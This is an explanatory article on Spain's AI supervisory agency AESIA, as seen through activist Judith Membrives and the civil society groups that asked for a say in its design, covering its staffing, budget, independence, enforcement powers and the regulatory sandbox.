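# Judith Membrives on AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency

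## Who is Judith Membrives, and what did her allies ask of AESIA?

Judith Membrives i Llorens is a Spanish digital rights activist and a member of Algorights, a network that promotes public participation in decisions about artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2022, Algorights and six allied groups drafted an open letter to the Spanish government to ask for a part in designing the country's new AI regulator, the Agencia Española de Supervisión de la Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA), now based in A Coruña, Galicia. Membrives's only known statement about AESIA under her own name is a single question about its hiring plans, which a journalist quoted in February 2023. The longer criticisms of the agency come from other people and from texts that organisations published jointly.

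### Membrives's work

Membrives studied communication and multimedia design and took a master's degree in philosophy, concentrating on science and technology. World IA Day's undated profile, *Judith Membrives i Llorens*, describes her as a user experience adviser to start-ups and a lecturer at the UOC, an online university in Catalonia. *AI, Rights and Democracy*, the programme for a series of talks at Canòdrom, a Barcelona centre for digital and democratic innovation, includes a biography of a speaker named only as Judith, who is almost certainly Membrives. The biography also mentions a background in technology consulting, ties to grassroots hacktivist groups and a planned doctorate on AI.

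She has also worked as digitalisation officer (*tècnica de digitalització*) for Lafede.cat, a federation of Catalan organisations for global justice. The Barcelona centre Canòdrom's *AI, Communication and Journalism* and Xarxa Punt TIC's *Vine el 30/03 a parlar sobre IA, drets humans i educació!* (2023) both give her that title. Xarxa Punt TIC, a Catalan government network of public computer centres, was advertising an online talk she gave on 30 March 2023. According to its write-up of the talk, *Artificial intelligence, human rights and education*, she argued that human beings make AI, so "power relations" run through it, and people need to supervise its most vulnerable points. She also warned that databases record existing inequalities, which AI can then perpetuate and enlarge. The write-up covers her views on AI in general and on education, but nothing about AESIA.

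Membrives's best-documented appearance for Algorights is a session on the European Union's AI law with Anabel Arias, held at Canòdrom on 31 May 2024. Canòdrom, Algorights and the Decidim Association organised it. According to Canòdrom's *How does the AI Act affect us?*, Membrives and Arias were to introduce the legal background and then open a debate with a panel of experts. The audience was to consider how the law protects people, whether it affects everyone equally and whether anyone can really feel safe under it. Canòdrom first listed both speakers as Algorights members, then changed only Arias's affiliation, to CECU, a consumers' federation. These announcements establish what Membrives spoke about and for whom, but not what she argued.

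Membrives is also credited as one of eleven reviewers of a report on power, inequality and AI from Oxfam Intermón, the Spanish branch of the aid organisation Oxfam. Other people wrote the chapters, including Sara Suárez-Gonzalo, who wrote the introduction, so the report's arguments are not necessarily Membrives's own.

### Why Spain created AESIA

AESIA exists because of the AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's law on AI. The Act sorts uses of AI by the risk they pose to people and bans a few. It allows others on condition that people know AI is involved. *The AI Act Explained*, a presentation from the European Commission's AI Office (Ulbrich, 2024), gives watermarking and labelling as examples for this tier. High-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, are also legal but are subject to the strictest duties.

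Many of these uses are listed in Annex III of the Act. The duties include human oversight, an assessment of risks and measures to reduce them, as IA Ciudadana (2023), a coalition of 16 Spanish social organisations, explained while the law was still under negotiation. The coalition wanted every listed system to count as high-risk. It objected that large technology companies had obtained a change to the draft that would let them judge for themselves whether a listed system was really high-risk, which it compared to letting the wolf decide whether to guard the hens. The final Act kept a version of the exemption, though companies cannot use it for systems that profile people. This makes the national supervisor more important, because it has to catch companies that class their own products too leniently.

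Each member state must designate authorities to enforce the Act. Spain moved well before it had to, providing for the agency in its state budget law for 2022, when the Act was only a proposal. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based organisation that investigates automated decision-making, looked into the plans in early 2023. Its article *What to expect from Europe’s first AI oversight agency* (2023) quotes Membrives. At the time, most other governments had not yet explained what they would do, and Spain's had officially announced little beyond the agency's location, A Coruña, which it had picked after a contentious competition between several candidates.

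The Council of Ministers approved the agency's statute on 22 August 2023. Van Quathem, Valat and Aleksiev (2023), in *Spain Creates AI Regulator to Enforce the AI Act*, expected the agency to start operating that December, but the minister for digital transformation, José Luis Escrivá, and the agency's president did not present it in A Coruña until 19 June 2024. According to *José Luis Escrivá* (Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, 2024), the agency would only then begin to select its specialist staff. Its director general appears to have taken up the post that summer, since AESIA (2025) marked the anniversary on 1 August 2025. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, about six weeks after the agency's presentation (MAPFRE Global Risks, *Ignasi Belda, director of AESIA*, 2026), and its duties apply in stages after that date.

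AESIA's statute gives it both promotional and supervisory duties. ECNL's *Case studies* (2024), a comparison of Spain and the Netherlands by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, lists those in Article 4: raising awareness and providing training, setting up ways to advise and alert society, cooperating with other supervisors, running regulatory sandboxes, and overseeing AI systems in use and on the market, especially where they could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

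A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which companies test AI systems against legal requirements. Spain presented one in the summer of 2022, with the European Commission's backing, and companies were to join voluntarily. A legal adviser to the government told AlgorithmWatch that legislators usually write a law and then look at its consequences, but in the sandbox companies would try out the rules first and officials would learn from the cases where discrimination could occur. The sandbox was also meant to help define how AESIA would work and how it would deal with Spanish AI companies. Businesses could therefore use their experience to influence the regulator before it opened, and the groups behind the open letter wanted a way to influence it too.

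### The open letter of September 2022

When Algorights and its allies wrote, AESIA had neither a statute nor any staff, and most decisions about it were still open. The English text, Fair Trials' *Civil society organizations claim our role to the Spanish Agency*, calls the plan for an agency "welcome news" and a historic opportunity. The organisations point out that Spain was due to chair the Council of the European Union from July to December 2023 and had volunteered as a pilot country for the AI Act. They write that it would therefore be incomprehensible for the government to pass up the help of organisations that already worked on the subject.

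They asked first that civil society organisations take part in designing and establishing AESIA and in setting its aims and objectives. Consulting them on a finished draft would hardly satisfy this request, because others would already have decided what the agency was for.

Second, the groups wanted AESIA to carry out "prudential supervision" that would guarantee fair algorithmic processes, transparency, and accountability for harmful or discriminatory effects. They did not define the phrase. In banking, it means continuously checking institutions to prevent failures, and the same idea fits here, with AESIA checking systems in operation rather than waiting for a scandal. The groups added that AESIA should direct its work mainly at the public and private entities that develop and implement algorithms. Because Spanish police and prison services had used risk-scoring software for years, including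 public entities would mean that AESIA, itself part of the state, had to check other parts of the state.

The groups also ask for independence and transparency, but the wording differs between the two language versions. In English they ask for "an independent body, transparent in its entire structure, composition, and mission remit". In Spanish, in Fair Trials' *Organizaciones de la sociedad civil reclamamos nuestra participación* (2022), they ask for a body that is independent in its structure, composition and remit. The Spanish version, which is presumably the one a Spanish ministry read, is therefore more specific about independence. This matters for an agency attached to a ministry, since a body can be open about its structure without being independent in it. In both versions, the groups also ask AESIA to promote algorithms that outsiders can audit and that someone can explain to the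 public, through tools and information that ordinary people can find and understand.

Finally, the groups called for a clear strategy for civil society participation in all AI policy, with formal, established channels of dialogue with the government, and for a public debate on the governance of algorithms centred on human rights and social justice. A formal channel gives organisations something to invoke if officials stop granting them informal meetings. Carme Artigas, then the secretary of state responsible for AI, met representatives within weeks but did not give them a role in the design.

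The letter doesn't specify a number of seats on any board, propose a budget or list the systems that AESIA should examine first. These omissions probably made it easier for very different organisations to sign, and for the government to agree with the letter's general aims without committing to anything.

Seven groups drafted the text:

- Lafede.cat, the federation where Membrives has worked
- Algorace, which works on racism and AI
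- Fundación Eticas, known for its audits of algorithms
- Civio, a transparency foundation that took the government to court over software used in awarding a subsidy
- Observatorio Trabajo, Algoritmos y Sociedad, which defends the rights of platform workers
- Komons
- Algorights

Sources differ on how many organisations backed the letter. Statewatch, a civil liberties group that signed it, gives the number as 60 in its account, *Spain*. AlgorithmWatch named Civio, Algorights and the workers' observatory and added "more than fifty" others. The copies at Fair Trials, a criminal justice organisation that also signed, list 50 signatures below the drafters, but ACICOM, a Valencian association, appears twice. That leaves 49 signatories and seven drafters, or 56 organisations, which is consistent with AlgorithmWatch's description but slightly below Statewatch's figure. Statewatch may have rounded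 or counted later additions, since the letter included a link for further sign-ups. A set of civil society proposals on Spain's Transparency Portal gives a lower figure of more than 40 organisations since 2022, but that covers several public letters together.

The signatories included European digital rights groups such as EDRi and Panoptykon, as well as archivists, librarians, taxi drivers, a federation of parents' associations and groups that represent domestic and care workers. One signatory, OdiseIA, is an association concerned with the social and ethical impact of AI. By early 2023 it had worked with the consultancy Deloitte on the government's compliance guides for companies.

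### Her own words and her allies' texts

No published version of the letter names an individual, and IA Ciudadana's 2023 declaration does not mention Membrives. AlgorithmWatch introduced her as a digital rights activist and did not present her as speaking for Algorights. Algorights, as a network, also signed AlgorithmWatch's European appeal, *EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*, whose signatories wanted the law to deal with the structural, social, political and economic effects of AI.

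It is reasonable to suppose that Membrives shared the letter's general aims. She has appeared in public for Algorights and worked for Lafede.cat, two of the seven groups that drafted it, and people seldom represent an organisation whose main demands they reject. Her remarks of March 2023 on power and human supervision are also consistent with the letter's second demand.

Little more than that can be inferred. Organisers' notices place her at Lafede.cat in March 2023 and in Algorights in May 2024, both after the letter, so they don't show whether she belonged to either group when it was written. Even if she did, she could have drafted a paragraph, opposed one, or had nothing to do with the text. Networks settle on wording that many people can accept, and a phrase like "prudential supervision" may have been one person's choice that the others accepted.

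Her only available comments about AESIA concern staffing, and on that subject she went further than the letter. She asked how the agency could observe the social impact of AI without people with backgrounds in the humanities or social sciences on its staff. The groups had not said which professions AESIA should recruit. The closest they came was a sentence containing the word "composition", in which they asked for independence or openness, depending on the language.

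## Can AESIA's staff judge the social impact of AI?

In autumn 2022, the Spanish government estimated that AESIA would need 40 workers, all of them state officials with technical, administrative or legal profiles. The journalist Pablo Jiménez Arandia reported the figure for AlgorithmWatch on 1 February 2023. He wrote that the absence of other profiles had raised suspicion among researchers and campaigners for algorithmic justice, and quoted Membrives, who asked how the agency would "observe the social impact of AI systems" without "humanist or social profiles" on its staff. She didn't specify disciplines or a number of posts.

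AESIA's staff would have to work with a small budget. The first reports put it at 5 million euros, and a large part of the final amount was to go to salaries. Carlos Ruiz de Toledo, a legal adviser in the office of Carme Artigas, the secretary of state, said the government meant to raise the sum before the agency opened. The Finance Ministry would have to agree, and money was already the main point of dispute between Artigas's department and other ministries. One option was to let AESIA keep the fines it imposed on companies and public bodies.

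### The argument behind her question

Membrives's question implies an argument that can be reconstructed with three premises: AESIA has to detect the harm that AI does to people and groups, detecting it takes expertise beyond code and law, and the planned staff lacked that expertise. If all three are true, the agency could not do an important part of its job.

VioGén, a system that Spanish police use in cases of gender violence, is a useful test. When a woman reports a violent partner or former partner, officers enter answers to a questionnaire, and the system estimates the risk that he will attack her again. This estimate helps determine how much protection she gets. According to AlgorithmWatch, the government wanted to apply new manuals of good practice to long-established systems, including VioGén.

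The first premise is sound. In AESIA's *Memoria y Plan Inicial de Actuación* (2024), its initial plan, the agency listed among its functions assessing the social impact of AI, promoting assessments that can identify discriminatory bias, and handling complaints from people whom AI systems affect. If VioGén consistently underestimated the danger to migrant women, that would be a social harm of just this kind. (Whether AESIA has authority over a police system is a separate legal question.)

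However, the plan raises doubts about how much of this work AESIA meant to do. In its table of objectives, the function that had included social impact was changed to "trends, ecosystems and solutions". AESIA listed eight activities under that heading, including studies of the industry's views, a map of Spain's AI capabilities and a catalogue of AI products. Only two dealt directly with harm or risk: reports on the impact of particular systems, and a periodic review of AI's strengths and weaknesses.

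VioGén illustrates the second premise. A computer scientist could check which answers affect the score most, and how often men attacked women whom the system had rated as low-risk. A lawyer could check whether an officer makes the final decision and whether the woman can challenge it. But these checks wouldn't show whether a woman answers freely when a relative interprets for her, or whether an officer who doubts a low score feels able to overrule it. The records also leave out women who never went to the police. Someone who knows enough about gender violence to ask useful questions would have to interview victims and officers.

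This is ordinary work for a sociologist or an anthropologist. A statistician or lawyer with long experience of such cases might also do it well, so the premise is stronger if it is about what staff know rather than which degrees they hold.

The third premise was the hardest to establish in 2023. "Administrative" describes the officials' jobs rather than their education, and Spain's general administrative corps accept graduates in any subject, so some of the 40 officials could have been sociologists. But an agency that hires a sociologist by chance may well assign her to unrelated work, such as procurement. Membrives could fairly say that the government had not planned for this expertise.

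### Collaborators, software and contractors

Ruiz de Toledo did not rule out opening the staff to outside professionals or collaborators in the following months, but he acknowledged that including them in a public body of this kind would be difficult to justify. He was probably thinking of the rules on public employment, which make it hard to bring people in informally.

Artigas also planned to automate as much of AESIA's monitoring as possible, which has an obvious appeal when a staff of 40 must supervise a whole country's AI. The government had commissioned a web-based tool for the agency's staff and for companies that use high-risk systems. The tool would analyse a system's code and datasets. Companies would use it to assess whether their systems complied with the law, and to keep checking them once they were on the market.

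Amparo Alonso Betanzos, an AI researcher who sat on the government's AI advisory board, told AlgorithmWatch that the board had been discussing partly automating audits. She thought software could measure some things, such as the data a system collects and the variables it uses, but said that "the interface with humans is more complicated". With VioGén, a tool might flag a variable that stands in for nationality, but it would not detect that officers had stopped questioning the scores.

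Her remark supports the second premise, and it carries some weight because she is a computer scientist who was advising the government. But she was talking about the limits of software, not about whom AESIA should hire. Engineers can also study how people use a system if they are given the time and training.

The government was also outsourcing much of the agency's design. Under a tender published in December 2022, contractors were to define AESIA's internal processes and the professional profiles it needed. The description of the staff as technical, administrative and legal may therefore have been provisional.

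The tenders also covered work close to what Membrives was asking about. They included a study of the risks AI poses to different groups, as part of a national plan to protect vulnerable people, and a "risk observation laboratory" to carry out informal audits of high-risk systems. Outside companies and Artigas's team were to do this work and hand the results to AESIA once it opened.

David Cabo, co-director of the transparency foundation Civio, argued that the agency's design should be in public hands. He warned that if the government put work out to tender instead of hiring civil servants, the knowledge would not stay within the agency. He suspected that officials were in a hurry to open the agency that year.

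Cabo's objection applies even if the contractors employ excellent social scientists. Suppose a consultancy interviewed victims and police officers and wrote a good report on VioGén. If the police then revised the questionnaire, AESIA would need a new study, and might have nobody who could carry it out or even tell whether the old findings still applied. Contractors are still useful, because a small agency cannot keep a permanent specialist for every use of AI, from hiring to border control. But AESIA needs at least a few people who can commission social research and recognise when it is bad.

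### What the agency planned in 2024

By August 2024 the government's estimate had hardly changed. AESIA planned to start with 23 people and grow to 41. It no longer planned to employ only officials, since ten of the 41 posts were for contract staff, including six external advisers. Ruiz de Toledo had mentioned this kind of opening, but AESIA listed the posts by rank and cost, without saying what the people in them should have studied.

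The plan also left few people to examine AI systems. Of the 41 posts, 15 were in the two subdirectorates for testing, certification and trends, and nine across the agency were secretarial. In the smaller starting team, the subdirectorate for supervision and sanctions had only a head, one technical specialist and a secretary. That specialist would have had little time for fieldwork, even with a background in sociology.

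AESIA estimated that it would spend exactly €5 million in 2024, with €2,508,181 for staff and €2,491,819 for everything else, so the plan did not include the increase that Ruiz de Toledo had hoped for. The largest item outside salaries was €1,173,100 for studies and technical work, almost a quarter of the total. The same money would have paid for 19 more employees at the average cost of the planned posts, about €61,000. AESIA could have used it to buy social research, but it did not specify the subjects of the studies, and research bought in this way would be open to Cabo's objection. These figures are estimates and do not show what the agency eventually spent.

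### Whom AESIA has recruited

A year later the agency was still well short of 41. AESIA (2025) reported in August 2025 that around 30 people were working at its premises in A Coruña and that it was recruiting "multidisciplinary professional profiles". It didn't break the staff down by discipline, but the job advertisements from that spring are more informative.

In early March 2025 the agency advertised ten posts for graduates at €40,000 a year. The contracts lasted 12 months, could be renewed for up to 12 more, and were tied to Spain's EU-funded recovery plan. AESIA's *Resolución del Director General* (2025) shows that people with degrees in sociology, social work, political science, psychology, gender studies or philosophy could apply, as could nurses and sports scientists. So the agency did not exclude the kind of candidates Membrives had in mind.

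The scoring favoured people who had studied or worked with digital technology. Before the interview, candidates could get up to 80 points, including 21 for postgraduate qualifications in AI, computing, mathematics or fields related to digitalisation and innovation. Someone with a doctorate in machine learning would get all 21, while a sociologist with a doctorate on domestic violence would presumably get none, which would limit her to 59 points. Work experience counted only if it was in AI, digital technology, innovation, or law and technology. A sociologist could therefore do reasonably well if she had spent years studying algorithms, but not if she had spent them working with victims.

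Later that month AESIA advertised 19 permanent posts. It announced the results 15 months later, in AESIA's *Resolución de la Dirección* (2026), dated 1 July 2026:

| Post | Advertised | Awarded |
|---|---|---|
| General graduate posts | 9 | 8 |
| Specialist in information technology for AI | 3 | 3 |
| Specialist in mathematics for AI | 1 | 1 |
| Adviser on AI innovation | 1 | 1 |
| Communications adviser | 1 | 1 |
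| Specialist in institutional relations | 1 | 1 |
| Adviser on regulated sectors | 1 | 0 |
| Specialist in industrial sectors | 1 | 0 |
| Specialist in energy and the environment | 1 | 0 |

None of the posts was specifically for a social scientist or an ethicist. AESIA's *Resolución de la Dirección* (2025), which set out the terms, required the advisers on innovation and on regulated sectors to have a degree in engineering, mathematics, physics or an equivalent subject. The communications adviser needed one in journalism, law or an equivalent. Applicants for the information technology specialist posts could earn points for training in the ethics of AI, but it was optional and in the same category as training in AI law.

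Apart from one of the general posts, the three posts that AESIA failed to fill were all for people who knew the sectors in which companies use AI. The rules did not let it transfer an unfilled post to another profile. Membrives asked only about the humanities and social sciences, but an agency without sector specialists has a similar difficulty, since it may understand a model well but know little about where the model is used.

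A social scientist could most easily have been hired for one of the eight general graduate posts. People in these posts support the supervision of AI systems, the sandbox, certification and public awareness work. Candidates needed a degree in any field on an approved list and at least six months' experience in AI, digitalisation or information technology. The agency again gave extra points for technical postgraduate qualifications, this time up to 24 out of 80.

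AESIA's *Valoración definitiva de méritos fase de concurso y convocatoria de entrevistas* (2026) lists 30 candidates for these posts, 12 of whom received points for such a qualification. Five of those 12 were among the eight who got the jobs. The other three successful candidates received no points under this heading, and one of them had the highest final score, so a technical master's degree was an advantage but not essential.

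AESIA published names and marks but not degrees, so we don't know what those three people studied. Even the other five may have taken a first degree in another subject before specialising in technology. The results therefore don't show whether AESIA hired a social scientist for any of these posts. But more than three years after Membrives asked her question, the agency had completed its main round of permanent recruitment without reserving a post for the expertise she thought was missing.

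The agency's size in late 2026 is also uncertain. The latest available headcount is about 30, from August 2025. The 15 new permanent employees can't simply be added to that figure, because some may already have worked there and temporary staff may have left as their contracts ran out. The agency was still recruiting in summer 2026. AESIA's *Resolución de 10 de agosto de 2026* (2026) advertised civil service posts by free appointment, which gives the appointing authority wide discretion to choose among eligible officials. No comparable figure for the agency's 2026 spending has been published, so the estimate for 2024 remains the most recent detailed budget.

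## How independent is AESIA, and what may it supervise?

The groups behind the 2022 open letter asked for an independent body, but Membrives has made no known statement of her own about AESIA's independence. The letter did not specify what the agency should be independent of. Ministers might tell it which cases to drop, and companies might win it over with money or jobs. Whoever sets its budget might give it too little money to act, or a manager might overrule its experts. AESIA is much better protected against some of these pressures than others.

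### What the statute provides

AESIA is least protected from ministers. The royal decree containing its statute, *Real Decreto 729/2023* (BOE, Spain's official gazette, 2023), attaches it to the ministry for digital policy through the Secretariat of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence (SEDIA). Whoever heads SEDIA is automatically AESIA's president. The Governing Council (*Consejo Rector*) appoints and removes the director on the president's proposal. The statute sets no fixed term for the director and no limits on the grounds for dismissal, and it requires the director to run the agency in line with the ministry's guidelines.

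The Governing Council has nine voting members:

- the president
- the director
- four officials from the digital ministry
- one official from the Finance Ministry
- one official from the industry ministry
- one outside expert on AI

The digital minister appoints every member except the president. Decisions need a simple majority, so the president, the director and the ministry's four officials can outvote the other three members. Two official advisory bodies jointly propose the outside expert, who could easily be the only member from outside the government.

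AESIA has had at least two directors. Teinteresa's *España constituye el Consejo Asesor Internacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) dates the first appointment to June 2024. Ignasi Belda has held the post, and Alberto Gago held it in September 2026, according to Economía Digital's *El director de la Aesia* (2026). The statute would not have protected either man from political pressure, though a change of director in little more than two years isn't evidence that there was any.

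Independence from industry is better in some respects. The director must work full time for AESIA and cannot take other work, paid or unpaid, and the ordinary civil service rules on conflicts of interest cover the staff. No company has a guaranteed seat on the Governing Council, although the outside expert is there to represent the AI "ecosystem", a word broad enough to include a company executive. The weak point is money, because Article 42 allows AESIA to accept donations and sponsorship from private companies and to charge them for services, without excluding those it supervises. AESIA also has to stimulate the AI market and can give prizes to organisations that obtain its quality seal, which may make it slow to investigate them.

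AESIA has little control over its budget. The Governing Council approves a draft, which then goes to the digital ministry, the Finance Ministry, the Council of Ministers and finally parliament. The same two ministries must also approve the four-year management contract that sets the agency's objectives and maximum staff. The statute does not list fines as income, though a general clause covers other revenue AESIA is permitted to receive. If AESIA could keep its fines, as the government once considered, it would depend less on ministers but would have a financial reason to fine people.

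The statute gives AESIA the most independence in technical judgement. Article 8 lists "technical independence" among the agency's principles and bases it on the training, specialisation and professional responsibility of the staff. It adds that AESIA will act with full autonomy in its work. The heads of its subdirectorates must be senior career civil servants, who would still have a profession to return to if they lost their posts. The Governing Council can also set up working groups of independent experts.

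But technical independence protects findings better than the decisions that should follow from them. An analyst may be free to write that a recruitment system rejects too many older applicants. The director decides whether to penalise the company, and the director answers to the president.

### When AESIA examines the government

In April 2026 the president of AESIA was also the secretary of state for AI, as the statute requires. This creates a conflict of interest, which is sharpest when the agency examines a system that the government uses. On paper, AESIA has strong power over public administrations. Under Article 26, it can investigate their AI systems on its own initiative and issue binding reports on whether they may start or continue using them. Before the AI Act took effect, AESIA could give only non-binding opinions on private companies' systems.

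Suppose a ministry uses AI to decide who receives a disability benefit, and AESIA's staff find that it wrongly rejects people with mental illnesses. A binding report would embarrass the minister responsible, a senior member of the president's own government. If the system belonged to the digital ministry, the president might have helped to choose it. The director would know who can propose a dismissal, and might decide that the evidence needed another year of study, even if the president never ordered anyone to bury the report. Outsiders would find this very hard to detect, because an investigation that never opens leaves few documents.

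None of this shows that a president has interfered in a case. Having a secretary of state in charge also has an advantage, because other ministries are less likely to ignore a senior colleague who asks for their documents than a small agency in A Coruña. But that advantage disappears when the president would prefer not to know what an inquiry would find.

### State agency or independent authority?

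Spanish law gives bodies that need more independence from the government the status of independent administrative authority. Law 40/2015, on the organisation of the public sector, reserves this status for bodies that supervise an economic sector or activity from outside and need functional independence or special autonomy to do so. The data protection agency is one such body, and its president serves a five-year term. The government can dismiss the president only on grounds set by law.

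The legal argument for giving AESIA the same status is that it supervises the use of AI, including by ministries, and cannot judge ministries fairly if one of their own senior officials leads it. Its work therefore needs the functional independence that this status exists to provide.

One argument for keeping AESIA a state agency, its present form, is that besides supervising AI it runs test programmes, trains people and promotes the use of AI, and it is reasonable for an elected government to direct this kind of work. Ministers also answer to parliament for what a state agency does. The AI Act is largely a product safety law, and ordinary government departments have long inspected products such as toys and machinery. Parliament also chose the form when it provided for a "state agency" in the budget law for 2022, so the government couldn't simply have picked another one when it wrote the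 statute.

These points justify ministerial control of promotion much better than ministerial control of investigations. The government could leave training and market development with SEDIA and give inspections to an independent authority. That authority would still have to explain itself to parliament, and courts could still overturn its decisions. The comparison with toys is also imperfect, because ministries rarely make toys but may well develop or operate high-risk AI systems.

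Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and their members to avoid anything incompatible with their duties. Member states must give the authorities adequate money and enough permanent staff, with expertise that includes fundamental rights as well as computing. The article does not prescribe a legal form, so a state agency does not automatically breach it.

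Whether AESIA complies depends on how strictly one reads "independently". On a lenient reading, it complies as long as nobody actually interferes in its cases. Data protection law supports a stricter reading. In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Germany for placing some data protection authorities under state supervision, holding that the mere risk of political influence was enough to compromise their work. But that law required "complete independence", and Article 70 omits the word "complete", so the court might accept less for AI. AESIA's form probably satisfies Article 70 when it supervises private companies. It is much harder to defend when the agency supervises the government, because the statute does not ban instructions in individual cases and leaves the director easy to remove.

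The AI Act has stricter rules on who may supervise high-risk systems in policing, border control, justice and elections. Article 74(8) requires the supervisor to be a data protection authority or to have equivalent guarantees of independence. AESIA's current statute does not provide those guarantees.

### What AESIA can inspect and punish

AESIA's undated self-description, *Información Institucional*, lists inspection, verification and sanctions under the AI Act among its functions. Its power to investigate is more secure than its power to sanction. The Act entitles market surveillance authorities to see a high-risk system's documentation and training data, and in some circumstances its source code.

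AESIA's power to fine is in doubt. The AI Act's provisions on penalties began to apply in August 2025, but they leave each country to write its own rules. In the memorandum to its AI bill, which appears in Boletín Oficial de las Cortes Generales' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), the Spanish government explained that only a law can define the offences, grade the penalties and give an authority the power to impose them. AESIA's statute is a royal decree, which ranks below a law. El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) nevertheless reported that AESIA had been fully able to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025. The government's account is more convincing, particularly as it had no obvious reason to understate its own agency's powers. If AESIA fined a company under the AI Act without the kind of law the government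 described, the company would have a strong ground for appeal.

Many of the rules AESIA is supposed to enforce are not yet binding. New transparency duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU had postponed protections against AI tools used in employment and migration, as de la Serna (2026) reported in *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general*.

The bill was meant to settle AESIA's powers. The Council of Ministers approved it on 26 May 2026, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026), and it went to a congressional committee in June. In August, the lower house's research service still treated it as pending in Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026). The parliamentary term then ended early, and more than 300 pending initiatives lapsed, as Civio's *Estas son las leyes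 en tramitación que caen* (2026) reported on 5 October. The AI bill was almost certainly one of them, so its provisions show what the government wanted but have no legal force.

The government planned to divide supervision among several authorities:

| Authority | Main systems it would have supervised |
|---|---|
| AESIA | Education, employment, critical infrastructure, most essential services and benefits, and systems with transparency duties |
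| Data protection authorities | Migration and border control, and most biometric identification and categorisation |
| General Council of the Judiciary | Policing and the courts |
| Financial and insurance supervisors | Credit scoring by the firms they supervise, and pricing of life and health insurance |
| Existing product safety authorities | AI in products they already regulate |

AESIA would also have supervised anything the bill did not assign to another body, and would have stood in for product safety authorities that reported a lack of money, staff or equipment. This is a lot to ask of such a small agency. Only career civil servants or staff with the legal status of a public authority could have carried out inspections. Contract staff, such as the graduates AESIA sought in March 2025, could presumably have advised on a case but not led an inspection.

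This division also matters for VioGén, the police system for gender violence cases. AESIA's statute covers systems used by public administrations, so the agency appears able to examine VioGén now. The bill would have given supervision of high-risk police systems to the General Council of the Judiciary, the body that governs Spain's judges. A sociologist at AESIA might then have been unable to work on VioGén unless the council asked the agency for help.

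Anyone could have complained through a single office at AESIA, which would have had ten working days to pass the complaint to the right authority. A rejected job applicant, for example, could have started an investigation by complaining, but would not have gained the right to take part in it or become a party to any penalty proceedings.

The largest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, were for prohibited uses of AI. Most breaches of the rules on high-risk systems would have carried a maximum of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, although the AI Act allows up to €15 million or 3%. For large companies, the limit would have been the higher of the two figures in each case. A company could also have halved its fine by admitting responsibility and paying early. Breaking the rules on hiring software might therefore have been fairly cheap for a large employer.

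Public bodies would not have faced fines, an exemption the AI Act permits. The supervisor would have declared the breach, issued a warning and ordered the body to correct it. The exemption is less lenient than it sounds, because a fine on a ministry mostly moves public money from one account to another, while an order to stop using a system can protect people immediately. That protection depends on the supervisor being willing to give the order, so the problem of AESIA's president applies here too.

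Supervisors also need to know which AI systems the state uses. The bill would have created an inventory of AI in national administrative procedures, with exceptions such as national security and benefit fraud detection. The fraud exception would have left out some of the systems most likely to harm poor people.

### Would the bill have made AESIA independent?

By itself, the bill would not have made AESIA independent. It gave the government six months after the law took effect to begin work on new rules for the agency, but set no deadline for finishing them. It also did not specify the agency's legal form. It cited Article 84 of Law 40/2015, which covers state agencies as well as independent authorities.

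The new rules were to guarantee AESIA's full independence and forbid any public or private body from instructing it on its supervisory work. Its managers were to have a transparent appointment procedure, a set term and protection from dismissal except on listed grounds. The agency was also to have sufficient money and staff. Most of these guarantees are missing from the 2023 statute, so the government had in effect accepted much of the criticism of its own design.

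The government wanted AESIA to supervise AI systems intended to influence how people vote, an area where Article 74(8) requires stronger guarantees. The bill delayed this power until the new rules on AESIA's status were in force, although most of the law would have applied the day after publication. The most likely explanation is that the government's lawyers did not think AESIA was independent enough yet.

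Even under the bill, SEDIA would have kept considerable influence. One of its directorates would have approved and monitored the organisations that certify high-risk systems, and SEDIA would have proposed which authority should supervise any newly prohibited practice. With the bill gone, the 2023 statute still applies, and the next government will have to decide whether to propose the guarantees again.

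## What part has civil society had in the agency, the sandbox and the national strategy?

Carme Artigas and her team met several representatives of the groups behind the 2022 open letter a few weeks after it came out. Participants told AlgorithmWatch that, despite her fine words, she dismissed the idea of involving them in designing AESIA. Four months later, the government had not contacted them again. No known account lists the attendees, so it is unclear whether Membrives was there.

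The silence came at a bad time for the campaigners, because Artigas's department was working on the agency's statute, which it hoped to finish by June 2023. It was already paying contractors to design the agency's procedures. As secretary of state, Artigas could reasonably decline to let campaigners draft the statute, but she could have kept them informed while officials wrote it.

On 17 May 2023, eight groups published a second letter, reproduced in Statewatch's *Open Letter to the Spanish Presidency of the Council* (2023). It had 61 signatories and was mainly about strengthening the AI Act. The groups also asked for a high-level meeting before Spain's presidency of the Council of the European Union began in July. Six of the eight, including Algorights and Lafede.cat, had drafted the 2022 letter. The other two were a Catalan human rights institute and CECU, the consumers' federation.

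Lafede.cat met SEDIA in 2023 to pass on the concerns of human rights organisations, according to its annual report, *Memòria 2023* (2025). The federation credits its work with important amendments to the AI Act but doesn't say which ones, and many other European organisations were pressing for similar changes. Membrives was on Lafede.cat's staff that year, when it was coordinating IA Ciudadana, so she could easily have helped to prepare the letter or the meeting. The report doesn't name the people who did.

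### The sandbox

Companies had a much clearer way to take part in the government's plans, through the regulatory sandbox. Artigas had presented it in summer 2022 with Thierry Breton, then the European commissioner for the internal market. Deloitte and OdiseIA drafted guides for it, with checklists and self-assessments for high-risk systems. Companies that volunteered would apply the requirements to their own systems, and officials would use the results to improve the guides.

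The government argued that testing before the rules applied would let officials spot discrimination early, which is a sensible but limited argument. For example, the AI Act requires human oversight of hiring software, but a company may not know what that involves until it has watched a recruiter use the program on a few hundred applications.

Delays weakened this reasoning. The sandbox was due to open in March or April 2023, already five months late. The government did not set its terms until that November, when it issued Royal Decree 817/2023. The decree kept entry voluntary, opened the sandbox to public bodies as well as companies, and left participants liable for any harm their systems caused. In June 2024, La Moncloa's *AESIA*, a set of slides from the prime minister's office, still listed creating an "innovation sandbox" among the agency's next steps.

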